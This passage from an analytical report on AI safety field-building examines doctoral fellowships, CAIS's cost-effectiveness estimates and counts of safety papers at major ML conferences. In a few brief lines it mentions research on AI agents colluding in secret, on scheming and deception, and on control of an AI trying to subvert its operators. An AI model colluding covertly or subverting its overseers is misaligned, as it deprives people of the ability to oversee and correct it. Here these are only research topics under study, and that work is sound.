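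The basic terms are similar to Open Philanthropy's. Fellows get tuition and fees for five years, $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. The institute also reimburses shortlisted applicants for the cost of applying to up to five doctoral programs.

The fellowship also requires a pledge about later employment. Fellows must acknowledge the institute's view that it does more harm than good to join a company, even on its safety team, if the company is racing to build AGI or superintelligence and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Fellows agree that if they join such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship, they will donate half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both them and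 the institute.

The institute says it wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest. The case for the pledge is reasonable. AI companies can pay far more than universities, and a funder that trains independent researchers may not want to end up recruiting for the companies it criticizes. Researchers who hope for a high salary at OpenAI may also be slower to publish work that embarrasses the company.

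But a lot of safety research happens inside these companies, on models that outsiders cannot fully examine, and a fellow who believes that work is valuable has to donate half their pay to do it. The pledge sets no end date for the donations, although someone who waits two years before joining owes nothing. The pledge also makes any later count of fellows' careers harder to interpret, because if few of them join AI companies, the reason may be that students who wanted to do so never applied.

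The Future of Life Institute will take no applications in the fall of 2026, saying it wants to reflect on the program and reassess its direction. The pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and its doctoral fellowships on AI governance in the United States and China. The institute's *Fellowships* gives no date for a decision.

Students can still find money elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another, chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applications for 2026. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that applications had risen by 35 percent in a year. Two of the new fellows have projects that would have fitted easily into the safety agendas. One will study how AI agents might coordinate in secret, and the other plans to use decoy agents to catch such agents colluding.

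### Where the fellows went

Open Philanthropy's published descriptions of the fellows date from when it chose them, so information about their later careers comes from their own pages and their employers'. The 2018 class is the most informative because its members have had the longest to finish their doctorates and choose what to do next. The table gives each fellow's latest known position, with a year where the information is old.

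| Fellow | Latest known position | Type of employer | Does the research concern safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | University | Yes: robustness |
| Chris Maddison | Assistant professor, Toronto | University | No: learning from limited data, medicine and biology |
| Ruth Fong | Lecturer, Princeton | University | Partly: interpretability |
| Jon Gauthier | Postdoctoral researcher, University of California, San Francisco | University | No: language and the brain |
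| Michael Janner | Researcher, OpenAI (2025) | AI company | No: language models and ChatGPT |
| Noam Brown | Researcher, OpenAI (joined 2023) | AI company | No: reasoning |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Research scientist, Bosch (2024) | Other company | Yes: safe exploration |

Four of the seven were at universities, two at an AI company and one at an engineering company. None was at a safety nonprofit or in government.

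Two of the students clearly work on safety in the ordinary sense. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes Raghunathan as building robust systems with guarantees, which continues her published work with Percy Liang on certified defenses. Berkenkamp's subjects, according to Bosch's *Our People*, include safe exploration, which means keeping a system from doing anything dangerous while it learns by trial and error.

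Fong is a borderline case. She develops ways to understand trained models and to design more interpretable ones, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*. Many people now call this safety research, but she was already doing it when she won the fellowship.

The others describe work that is further from safety. Maddison studies how the structure of data gives rise to AI systems' abilities (*Chris J. Maddison*), and Gauthier builds computer models of how people understand and produce language. Janner's description of his job listed large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT (*Michael Janner*). It does not mention safety, though he may well think about it in that job.

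This is a modest result for a fellowship meant to improve the outcome of advanced AI, though roughly what one would expect from Olsson's comment. The result is much better when judged by academic careers. Raghunathan and Maddison now have positions in which they can supervise their own students, and one of the two works on safety.

Several fellows from later classes had more direct effects on the field. Hendrycks went on to direct CAIS. Ethan Perez, also from the 2020 class, joined Anthropic to work on safety, and Adam Gleave, from 2022, co-founded FAR AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which develops language models. These people are easy to trace because they became prominent, so they are a poor sample of their classes. But one organization like CAIS could matter more than the average career of everyone else, and an average would not show that.

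The Future of Life Institute gives a current job for only one of the Buterin fellows, Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at Toronto. It lists the other 16 by university, including six at Berkeley. Many of them won their fellowships too recently to have finished a five-year doctorate, so it is too early to judge where they will settle. The class lists have also changed. In August 2026 the institute listed Yawen Duan at Cambridge in the class of 2023, but by October it listed him at Oxford in the class of 2026.

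Three of the eight fellows from 2022 were first authors of work that bears directly on the safety campaigns. Usman Anwar led *Foundational Challenges*, Stephen Casper led the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Alexander Pan led the paper that introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Anwar, Casper and Cynthia Chen, another 2022 fellow, also co-wrote a paper about the limits of training AI with human feedback. That is some evidence of a peer group among the fellows, though researchers with similar interests often meet without a fellowship.

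Jin's laboratory shows that funding one student can lead to safety research by several people. The institute lists 11 safety papers from the laboratory, many with first authors other than Jin. Two appeared at NeurIPS, one in 2022 and one in 2024, and most of the rest appeared at conferences and workshops on language. Their subjects include making language models safer, political bias, content moderation and human rights. Several of the papers would not obviously meet the institute's own definition of existential safety research, so the institute seems to apply that definition less strictly to results than to applications.

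### Would they have done the same research anyway?

Both programs chose students who were already doing very well. Such students rarely struggle to find support for a doctorate, so their later success is weak evidence of what the fellowships achieved. Before winning the Open Phil fellowship, Brown had built Libratus, the first AI system to defeat top human players at no-limit poker, and Maddison had been a founding member of the team behind AlphaGo, the Go-playing system. Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, from the 2019 class, had each won a best paper award at ICML.

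The fellowship may have made little difference even to some fellows who stayed in safety. Raghunathan would very likely have continued to study robustness without it, since she was already in her second year at Stanford under Liang, who had his own Open Philanthropy grant, and she also received a Google fellowship. Gleave was in his fifth year when Open Philanthropy chose him, and had already shown that an opponent behaving almost at random could defeat some game-playing agents.

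The fellowship's effect on Hendrycks is harder to judge. He was already working on safety when he won it, but it may have given him time to write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and plan an organization, work that few supervisors' grants would have funded.

When a fellowship pays a student's salary, the supervisor can also use the freed grant money to fund another student. In that case, Open Philanthropy has paid for an additional doctoral student, but not necessarily one who works on safety.

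As with the computing cluster and the laboratory grants, the best comparison would be with unsuccessful applicants, especially those who just missed selection, but the numbers are small. If half of the 41 fellows later worked on safety, compared with 30 percent of 41 runners-up, the difference would be important but slightly less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. Pooling the results with those of other fellowships would help.

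The fellowships probably mattered most for students who had just started, had no sympathetic supervisor, and were undecided between safety and something else. Open Philanthropy also welcomed fifth-year students and those who already had funding, which made it less likely to find such people. The Buterin fellowship was better designed for them, but only if they already knew they wanted to work on existential risk.

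### Publicly funded students in Britain

Britain also paid for doctoral students in safe AI, though it did not give existential risk as the reason. In February 2019, UK Research and Innovation, its main public research funder, announced a £100 million investment in AI training that included a new center for doctoral students. King's College London leads the center with Imperial College London, according to *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (King's College London, 2019).

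The center trains students in groups, on a four-year program that covers ethics and law as well as technical AI. Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 fully funded places on a mailing list for entry in September 2022, one more than Open Philanthropy's largest class. Companies have also committed more than £1 million, and they sponsor students, offer placements and help teach.

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI takes a very different approach from Open Philanthropy, which picked individuals and let them choose their methods. The center favors symbolic AI, in which a system represents its knowledge and reasoning explicitly, for example as logical rules. Its *Training the next generation of experts* says this is because researchers can verify explicit models and sometimes guarantee that they will behave correctly. That is a good reason, but language models do not work this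 way. The center's four-year program was announced in 2019, so it could hardly produce graduates before 2023, by which time much of AI research had turned to language models. Letting students choose their own methods protects them better against that kind of change.

Some students at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI have moved close to the concerns of the safety campaigns. The center's *Student News* reports that Richard Willis was leaving for a postdoctoral post, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate cooperative behavior. Lennart Wachowiak studies how robots can explain their actions, a topic from the older research on trustworthy AI.

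King's College London has since built another doctoral program on the center. Its *STaR-AI* describes the program as covering safe, trusted and responsible AI. Neither the Open Phil fellowship nor the Buterin fellowship has a successor under its own name, and neither was taking applications in the fall of 2026.

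## How did the organizers estimate the value of their own programs?

An organization that runs courses, competitions and socials needs a common measure to decide which to repeat. The Center for AI Safety published one in July 2023, along with estimates of what its programs achieved per dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers the Trojan Detection Challenge and the 2022 NeurIPS workshop and social. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers ML Safety Scholars and several other student programs.

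### A year of research as the unit

CAIS measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity, does the work now, remains in AI, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. CAIS counted a year of other people's work as more or less than one QARY, depending on how it differed from this standard.

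For example, CAIS valued an hour of a professor's work at ten times an hour of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth of a scientist's. An hour of a professor's work therefore counted as much as 100 hours of a doctoral student's. CAIS also rated topics by relevance, giving adversarial robustness 1, Trojans 10, its favorite topics 100, and many ordinary machine learning topics 0.

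For one participant, the number of QARYs over a career is

QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*,

where *s* is the weight for the person's role and *a* is their ability. The other terms can change over the 60 years: *h* is time spent on research, *r* the topic's relevance, *p* productivity compared with the person's peak, *w* the discount for work done later, and *q* the chance that the person is still in AI. CAIS calculated this total with the program and without it. The difference, added up over all participants, is the program's benefit.

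CAIS illustrated the formula with an imaginary program that spends $100,000 on 100 scientists of average ability. The scientists would otherwise all work on topics with a relevance of 0, but the program gives each a 1 percent chance of working on adversarial robustness. On average, one scientist changes topic, which raises the group's average relevance by 0.01. If they all work for 60 years at full productivity and CAIS does not discount later work, each produces an average of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 more QARYs. The program therefore produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

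### How much the Trojan competition changed research

CAIS estimated the competition's effect in the same way. It believed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already spending half of their research time on relevant Trojan work, and the other half on topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance was therefore

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

CAIS then assumed that the competition would shift 2 percent of their later research toward Trojans. Half of that 2 percent would have been on Trojans anyway, so the new average was

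0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15.

Entrants worked entirely on Trojans during the competition, but it took up only a very short part of their careers. CAIS expected engineers to return to their previous topics afterwards.

Almost all of the long-term benefit therefore comes from a gain of 0.1 on a starting value of 5.05. A change that small would be very hard to detect in the publications of about 200 entrants, even if it were real.

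### Why a $5,200 social came out on top

The table gives CAIS's results for its own programs and for paying researchers directly to work on Trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS ML Safety social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS ML Safety workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
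| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

The social scored about 75 times as high per dollar as the Trojan competition, mainly because it cost only about $15 per participant, compared with about $300. It also attracted more professors, while many of the competition's entrants were engineers. A forum reader who ran CAIS's code found that the social's 310 or so attendees counted as 680 scientists, while the competition's 210 entrants counted as only 65. The social therefore cost about a twentieth as much per person, and each person counted for about seven times as much. CAIS assumed that the social changed people's research about half as much as the competition did, so multiplying the three factors gives an advantage of roughly 70 times.

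The average relevance of the social's attendees rose by about 0.05, and 680 × 0.05 × 60 years is about 2,100 QARYs before any adjustment for time. CAIS then discounted the value of research by 20 percent for each year into the future. Together with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, this made 60 years of research worth a little more than four years of research today and reduced the total to 150 QARYs.

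CAIS chose such a steep discount because new research areas often grow exponentially, so people who join early face less competition for good problems and have more influence on the area's direction. It suggested that if one kind of interpretability research had started a year earlier, it might have had 20 percent more researchers by 2023. But CAIS acknowledged that other people might prefer later research, which can use more advanced AI systems and better concepts.

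The discount matters a lot when comparing students with professionals, because undergraduates will not do most of their research for years. Before the adjustments for time, undergraduate stipends scored 18,000 QARYs per million dollars and the Trojan competition scored 5,500. Afterwards the competition was slightly ahead. ML Safety Scholars lost about 98 percent of its estimated value through these adjustments, but it would have scored poorly without them. CAIS thought the course had changed the relevance of students' future research relatively little, which seems plausible since most of them were already sympathetic to safety. CAIS had already discontinued the course, so the low score did not cause its closure.

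### The comparison with funding researchers

CAIS estimated that paying a scientist to study Trojans for a year would produce 84 QARYs. It assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and would otherwise have worked on something with a relevance of 0. Multiplying the scientist's ability of 10 by the research's relevance of 10 gives 100 QARYs before adjustments for time and productivity.

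A reader asked why the doctoral student's score was so much lower, and CAIS replied with a rough calculation. CAIS gave a student a tenth of a scientist's weight, assumed the student was about half as productive as at the peak of a career, and discounted the work because much of it would be done several years later. Over five years, that gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5 QARYs, close to the full calculation's 8.7.

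However, CAIS assumed that five years of funded work on Trojans would have no effect on what the student did after the funding ended, even though it allowed a brief visit to a social to affect a person's research for the rest of their career.

This makes the doctoral funding look much worse than it should. CAIS valued the average new graduate at 0.67 scientists, because some become professors. If the student kept working on Trojans, the same weights would add nearly 100 QARYs, before accounting for lower productivity and the chance of leaving AI. The score would rise from 35 per million dollars to around 400, about the same as the Trojan competition. That estimate is too generous, since some students change topics and some would have moved into safety without the money. But CAIS's numbers are poor evidence that socials and competitions are better than fellowships.

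### Where the numbers came from

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its code, and its *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* sets out the inputs so that other people can change them. CAIS acknowledged that most of the assumptions came from other people after "a short moment of thought", and that staff then adjusted them to be consistent with one another and to settle differences of opinion.

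The main weakness is the estimate of how much each program changed people's research. The Center for AI Safety asked practitioners with experience of the programs what they thought participants worked on before and afterwards. It called this "not a robust method" for such an important number, and wanted future evaluations to compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group. For the workshop, researchers whose papers were narrowly rejected could serve as the control group.

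Researchers also disagree about which topics matter. In the formula, moving someone from a topic with a relevance of 0 to one with a relevance of 10 is worth the same as a 1 percent chance of moving them to one with a relevance of 1,000. CAIS found that two plausible views about relevance could produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Someone who accepted all of CAIS's other assumptions could therefore value the social at less than 0.15 QARYs instead of 150.

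Other assumptions mattered less, at least for the workshop and the competition. The social's estimate was less stable because its budget was small. Only about $2,600 was left after fixed costs, so somewhat higher staff costs might have left no money to host anyone.

### Readers' objections to the social's score

A reader commenting on *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* was surprised that a single social would raise attendees' average relevance by 25 percent, from 0.206 to 0.257, and suggested that the organizers might know of a particularly valuable collaboration that had started there. The total benefit came to about half a QARY per attendee, equivalent to about six months of a scientist's work on adversarial robustness. CAIS had based attendance on a very rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes.

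The reader traced the increase to one line of code, which calculated 0.2 × 3 + (2/10) × 100 and divided the result by 400, the number of attendees. The reader guessed that this meant 103 people had each gained 0.2 QARYs. But when somebody else asked about the method, CAIS explained that the method multiplied the likelihood of people working on each topic by the topic's relevance. If so, CAIS seems to have expected 0.2 people to move to a topic with a relevance of 3 and another 0.2 to move to one with a relevance of 100.

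If so, the 25 percent increase is less strange than it looks, because the typical attendee does not have to change. But about 97 percent of the social's estimated value then comes from a roughly one-in-five chance that one person out of 400 takes up one of CAIS's favorite topics. That could easily happen at a good social, but the chance could also easily be one in fifty, which would reduce the social's score by nearly 90 percent, to about the same level as the workshop's.

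The reader also noticed that the code divided by 400 attendees, although its simulations averaged about 312. This inconsistency is minor compared with the uncertainty about whether anyone changed topic.

Another reader asked how CAIS had estimated the number of people each program converted to safety research. CAIS replied that its process was far from perfect and that it would prefer to survey participants before and after a program. It acknowledged that better methods might contradict its numbers. But it argued that the ranking of the programs did not depend very heavily on conversions, because the programs' assumed effects on relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while their costs per participant differed by a factor of about 20.

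The reader was rightly unconvinced. The assumed effects were similar because practitioners and CAIS staff had guessed they were. Entering a competition can take weeks and requires learning about the topic, while visiting a social can take a few minutes. If the social's real effect on each person was a hundredth of what CAIS assumed, its score would fall from 29,000 to 290, below the competition's. The reader thought the method might help an organization turn its own intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders could learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were.

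A survey by Coefficient Giving provides a limited outside check. In 2023, the organization asked 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, important work on catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by one of its grantmakers, lists the most common answers. University groups came first, with 82 mentions. The list includes influences with as few as five mentions, but no CAIS program. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when CAIS's programs had barely begun, and the respondents were not a sample of machine learning academics.

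### What the estimates are still useful for

The estimates are most useful for comparing two versions of the same program, because many of the doubtful assumptions affect both equally. CAIS calculated that its workshop would have produced 250 QARYs instead of 360 if it had offered $75,000 less in prizes, so the last $75,000 added only 110 QARYs, compared with 250 from the first $35,000. CAIS still had to guess how many researchers would have entered for less money, but that is much easier to guess than how a workshop changes somebody's career, and CAIS could test it by offering smaller prizes.

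CAIS also modeled an imaginary prize for research on making AI systems averse to power. It gave this topic a relevance of 100, compared with 10 for Trojans, and the imaginary prize scored about 25 times as high per dollar as the real competition. Most of that advantage comes from the relevance number CAIS chose. The comparison is still useful in practice, because if some topics really are ten times as important as others, an organizer should spend more effort choosing the topic than saving money on the event.

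The table is a poor guide to dividing a large budget. CAIS expected socials to scale badly, so it did not conclude that it should drop workshops and competitions. Only a limited number of people at a conference might come to a social, so spending $110,000 on one would not produce 21 times the benefit. CAIS also left out interactions between programs. If a professor went to the social and the workshop and then changed topic, both programs could get credit for the same change.

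It is unclear how far CAIS followed its own estimates. It kept running socials, including one on the safety of AI agents that it organized with Britain's AI Security Institute (NeurIPS, 2025). But in 2024 it also launched the much more expensive SafeBench competition, and CAIS could have made both decisions for other reasons.

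## How much safety research do the main conferences now publish?

AI safety research rose from an estimated 0.3 percent of papers accepted at the main machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. The estimate comes from a group of researchers who in 2026 had a language model classify every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2 percent) as AI safety research. This share is one of the better measures of how machine learning researchers regard the subject, because a place in the main track of a large conference can't simply be bought.

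### How the researchers counted

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, put each paper into one of four classes: safety; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; or general capabilities. The safety class was for research on misaligned AI and on the risks of the most advanced models. The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the work.

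To find the organizations behind the safety papers, the researchers then searched each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model checked every match to separate an author's employer or a funder from a passing mention.

| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
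| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370. The conferences grew by about a third that year, but this explains little of the increase, since there would have been only about 136 safety papers in 2024 if their share had stayed the same.

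The researchers report a roughly 25-fold rise over the whole period, which is correct but measured from a base of only nine papers. From 2020 to 2022 the conferences accepted 105 safety papers, or 0.8 percent of the total. The 2026 share is about ten times that, and this tenfold rise is probably the safer figure to use.

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which was due to tell authors its decisions on 24 September and opens in Sydney on 6 December. If NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3 percent of them are about safety, it will add about 440 safety papers and bring the year's total to about 1,440. The overall share has almost certainly risen since 2025, because it would fall back to 6.1 percent only if NeurIPS had accepted as few as about 50 safety papers, less than 1 percent of its total.

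### A second count with similar results

*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, covers 69,290 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: the three main conferences, the broader AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language and three on ethics and society. Safety papers made up 1.5 percent of the total in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025. The three-conference count gives 1.5, 4.2 and 6.1 percent for the same years.

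The two counts agree, but they could easily share mistakes, because Silva and Oduro used almost the same four classes and later versions of the same DeepSeek model. Still, the counts show that the growth was not limited to three conferences.

Research on AI ethics, which appears at many of the same venues, stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers throughout. Safety overtook it in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Silva and Oduro counted papers to argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers they found names a Black community in its abstract. They acknowledge that their definitions put most research on racial bias in the ethics category, so the definitions partly explain this result.

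### What the papers are about

Four topics account for nearly three quarters of the safety papers at the three main conferences.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check) | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
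| Monitoring | 53 |
| The other nine topics together | 159 |

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* did not include interpretability, the largest topic, among its twelve problems, so the number of interpretability papers is not evidence that academics were following that agenda.

The smallest topics include some that matter to people worried about existential risk. In those eight years the conferences published 34 papers on scheming and deception and 9 on control, which means getting useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to subvert its operators.

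The two counts show similar amounts of safety research but differ in which papers they include for the early years. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, whereas Silva and Oduro found that more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models. They counted attacks on language models as safety but attacks on specialized image classifiers as reliability, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

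### Who wrote and funded them

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to an organization or funder on the researchers' list. In 2026, 150 (16 percent) of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had one. The number of papers without a connection grew from 4 to 804.

The connected share seems to have shrunk more than the slight decline the researchers describe. They found about 600 connected papers over the whole period, so around 450 of the roughly 1,330 papers they could read from before 2026 must have been connected. That is about a third, twice the proportion in 2026.

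The researchers' search covers only organizations on the list and only the first part of the acknowledgments, and they estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations. Allowing for that would raise the 2026 figure by only a point or two. More importantly, the search cannot detect influence that isn't recorded in a paper. A student who took a CAIS course, or a professor whose safety grant ended before the project began, may well count as unconnected.

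Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, or about 5 percent. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk, appears in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Some of the 120 may describe work well under way before the funding arrived, as with David Bau's 2022 paper on editing facts in a language model.

The ranking of organizations depends heavily on how one assigns credit. MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, seems to have led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, an AI institute in Quebec (46), and Google DeepMind (42). But a company counts as the leader only when its own staff lead the paper, while a training program can count even if it appears only in the acknowledgments. The researchers also say they credited Mila too readily. Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic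 on 51.

### A much larger count with a smaller share

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a source of research data at Georgetown University, tracks research well beyond the conferences. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, about 2 percent of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that time, but AI research as a whole also grew. ETO's earlier estimate, in *The state of global AI safety research*, was 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, also about 2 percent.

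ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly, as research that focuses on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in the real world with few harmful side effects. The definition includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, and some work on training the people who use AI. It usually excludes privacy research, theoretical arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas, so *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would probably not count, although many papers on the problems it describes would.

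To apply the definition to so many articles, staff at Georgetown labeled a sample by hand and then wrote simple rules for recognizing safety research. They kept the rules whose matches were correct at least 74 percent of the time and used them to train a classifier. They considered using the year of publication as a clue. If the final rules used it, the classifier may be more likely to label recent articles as safety research, which would exaggerate the growth.

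ETO has since published figures by country for 2019 to 2024. American organizations contributed to 11,829 articles, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66 percent over the period and Chinese output by 365 percent, but the United States still produced far more.

ETO's successive estimates are not consistent enough to use as a time series. For 2018 to 2023, it estimated that 30 percent of about 45,000 articles were American, or roughly 13,500. Its American figure for 2019 to 2024 is more than 1,500 lower, even though American researchers published more in 2024 than in 2018. ETO has probably revised its data or how it assigns articles to countries.

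### Why one count gives 8 percent and another gives 2

The table shows why it would be a mistake to conclude that safety research is four times as common at the main conferences as in AI research generally. Some rows combine several years of the three-conference count so that the periods match more closely.

| Count | Period | Definition | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main conferences, latest year | 2026 | Narrow | 999 | 8.3% |
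| Main conferences, all years | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Main conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 1,320 | 3.2% |
| Silva and Oduro's ten venues | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Main conferences | 2019–2023 | Narrow | 215 | 0.9% |
| ETO, all English-language AI research | 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 | About 2% |

The choice of years matters most in this comparison, because ETO's 2 percent covers a period that ended before the largest increase. From 2019 to 2023, the main conferences' share was 0.9 percent, less than half of ETO's figure, so the order reverses when similar years are compared.

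Much of the remaining difference comes from the definitions. An archive might contain just three papers, one that makes an image classifier work better in fog, one that explains a lending program's decisions to the people it turns down, and one that finds a new way to jailbreak a chatbot. All three fit ETO's definition, so the archive would be 100 percent safety research. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, the first is reliability research and the second is ethics, so only the third counts as safety and the share would be 33 percent.

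Much of what CAIS promoted as ML safety has the same problem as the paper on fog. Calibration and anomaly detection for ordinary classifiers probably fall under reliability in both narrow counts. Someone who considers them safety research should regard 8.3 percent as too low for 2026 and 0.3 percent as far too low for 2019. The rise would then look less steep, because robustness was already popular in 2019.

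Under a narrow definition, the number of safety papers can also rise just because researchers change what they experiment on. Suppose a laboratory publishes five papers a year on attacking image classifiers and then switches to attacking language models. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, its output of safety papers rises from zero to five a year, although the same people are still studying attacks. The new papers may well be more useful for safety, but the researchers are not necessarily more concerned about it.

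Silva and Oduro measured the effect of definitions by comparing their labels with those from Roytburg and Miller's broader study of co-authorship. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning.

The remaining difference is which publications are counted. If 45,000 articles are 2 percent of AI research, ETO's collection contains about 2.25 million, roughly a hundred times as many as the main conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023. Safety could therefore become a major topic at these conferences without noticeably changing ETO's share. The conference counts are more relevant for judging a campaign aimed at machine learning academics.

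### Earlier attempts to count

Researchers disagreed just as much about what counts as safety research before language models could sort papers. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used safety keywords to search a map that groups papers by the other papers they cite. They then read samples to find the groups in which at least 40 percent of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight groups, with 15,197 papers in total, covering robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be.

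The largest group had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. Robustness research had grown slowly from about 2015 and quickly from about 2017. By comparison, the three-conference count contains just 66 safety papers from 2019 to 2021. Toner and Acharya warned that their groups included some irrelevant papers and missed many relevant ones. Even so, their work made safety look like an already large field in 2022, when by the newer count it hardly existed.

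The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, compiled in 2020, used a much stricter test. It was meant to include only research that would not have happened without concern about the safety of transformative AI (TAI). One compiler wrote that the papers by Hendrycks, the leader of the campaign to bring safety into machine learning, were "very borderline" and, on reflection, should probably have been left out. The compiler thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody was worried about transformative AI, so by this test Hendrycks had written little or no safety research.

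Nobody can reliably tell from an abstract why a researcher wrote a paper, though it is reasonable to care about motive. Counting safety papers by motive also gets harder as a campaign succeeds, because more of the papers come from people who work on safety for ordinary academic reasons.

In a 2025 literature review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications on AI safety increased from 2016 onward and that safe reinforcement learning was especially prominent. The three-conference count has no separate category for safe reinforcement learning among its 17 topics, and Silva and Oduro's classifier put some papers on it under general machine learning.

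### Classifier mistakes

When a topic is rare, even an accurate classifier can distort the count. If the model wrongly labeled 1 in 500 non-safety papers as safety, it would add about 5 false papers in 2019, when the total was 9, and about 22 in 2026, when the total was 999. If it had missed five real safety papers in 2019, the share would have grown 16-fold since then, not 25-fold. The figures from 2024 onwards are much less sensitive to such errors.

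The three-conference count was published with the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so that others can correct it, but without an error rate. Silva and Oduro tested their labels more thoroughly by giving samples to a second model from a different company. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89.

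The models did worse at judging whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper or just a side note. They agreed on 85 percent of papers, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed this test and the models would often have agreed by chance. One of the researchers read the abstracts they disagreed on. In 30 disputes over whether to keep a paper at the first stage, the main model was wrong 18 times, each time by keeping a paper it should have dropped. The second stage is meant to remove such papers. However, nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both could have been wrong.

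### Fashionable abstracts

A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts measures how researchers present their work. Researchers write abstracts to persuade reviewers, and once safety becomes popular, someone with a new training method has a reason to describe it as a way to make models safer. The count of safety papers would then rise with little change in the research.

Silva and Oduro's two-stage count suggests that superficial relabeling is a poor explanation for most of the growth in safety papers. They first kept any paper that might be about safety, then removed papers in which safety was a side note. If authors were increasingly adding a stray sentence about safety, the proportion removed should have grown. Instead, the gap between the two stages stayed at about 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year while the share of safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent, so the proportion removed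 fell sharply. This does not rule out authors who build a whole abstract around a safety motive they don't really have.

Authors may also have hidden their interest in safety in earlier years. Hendrycks and his coauthors kept "AGI" out of their 2021 agenda, and students worried about hostile reviewers had at least as much reason to be discreet. If researchers later became more open, the apparent growth overstates the increase in safety research.

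### Research that never reaches a main track

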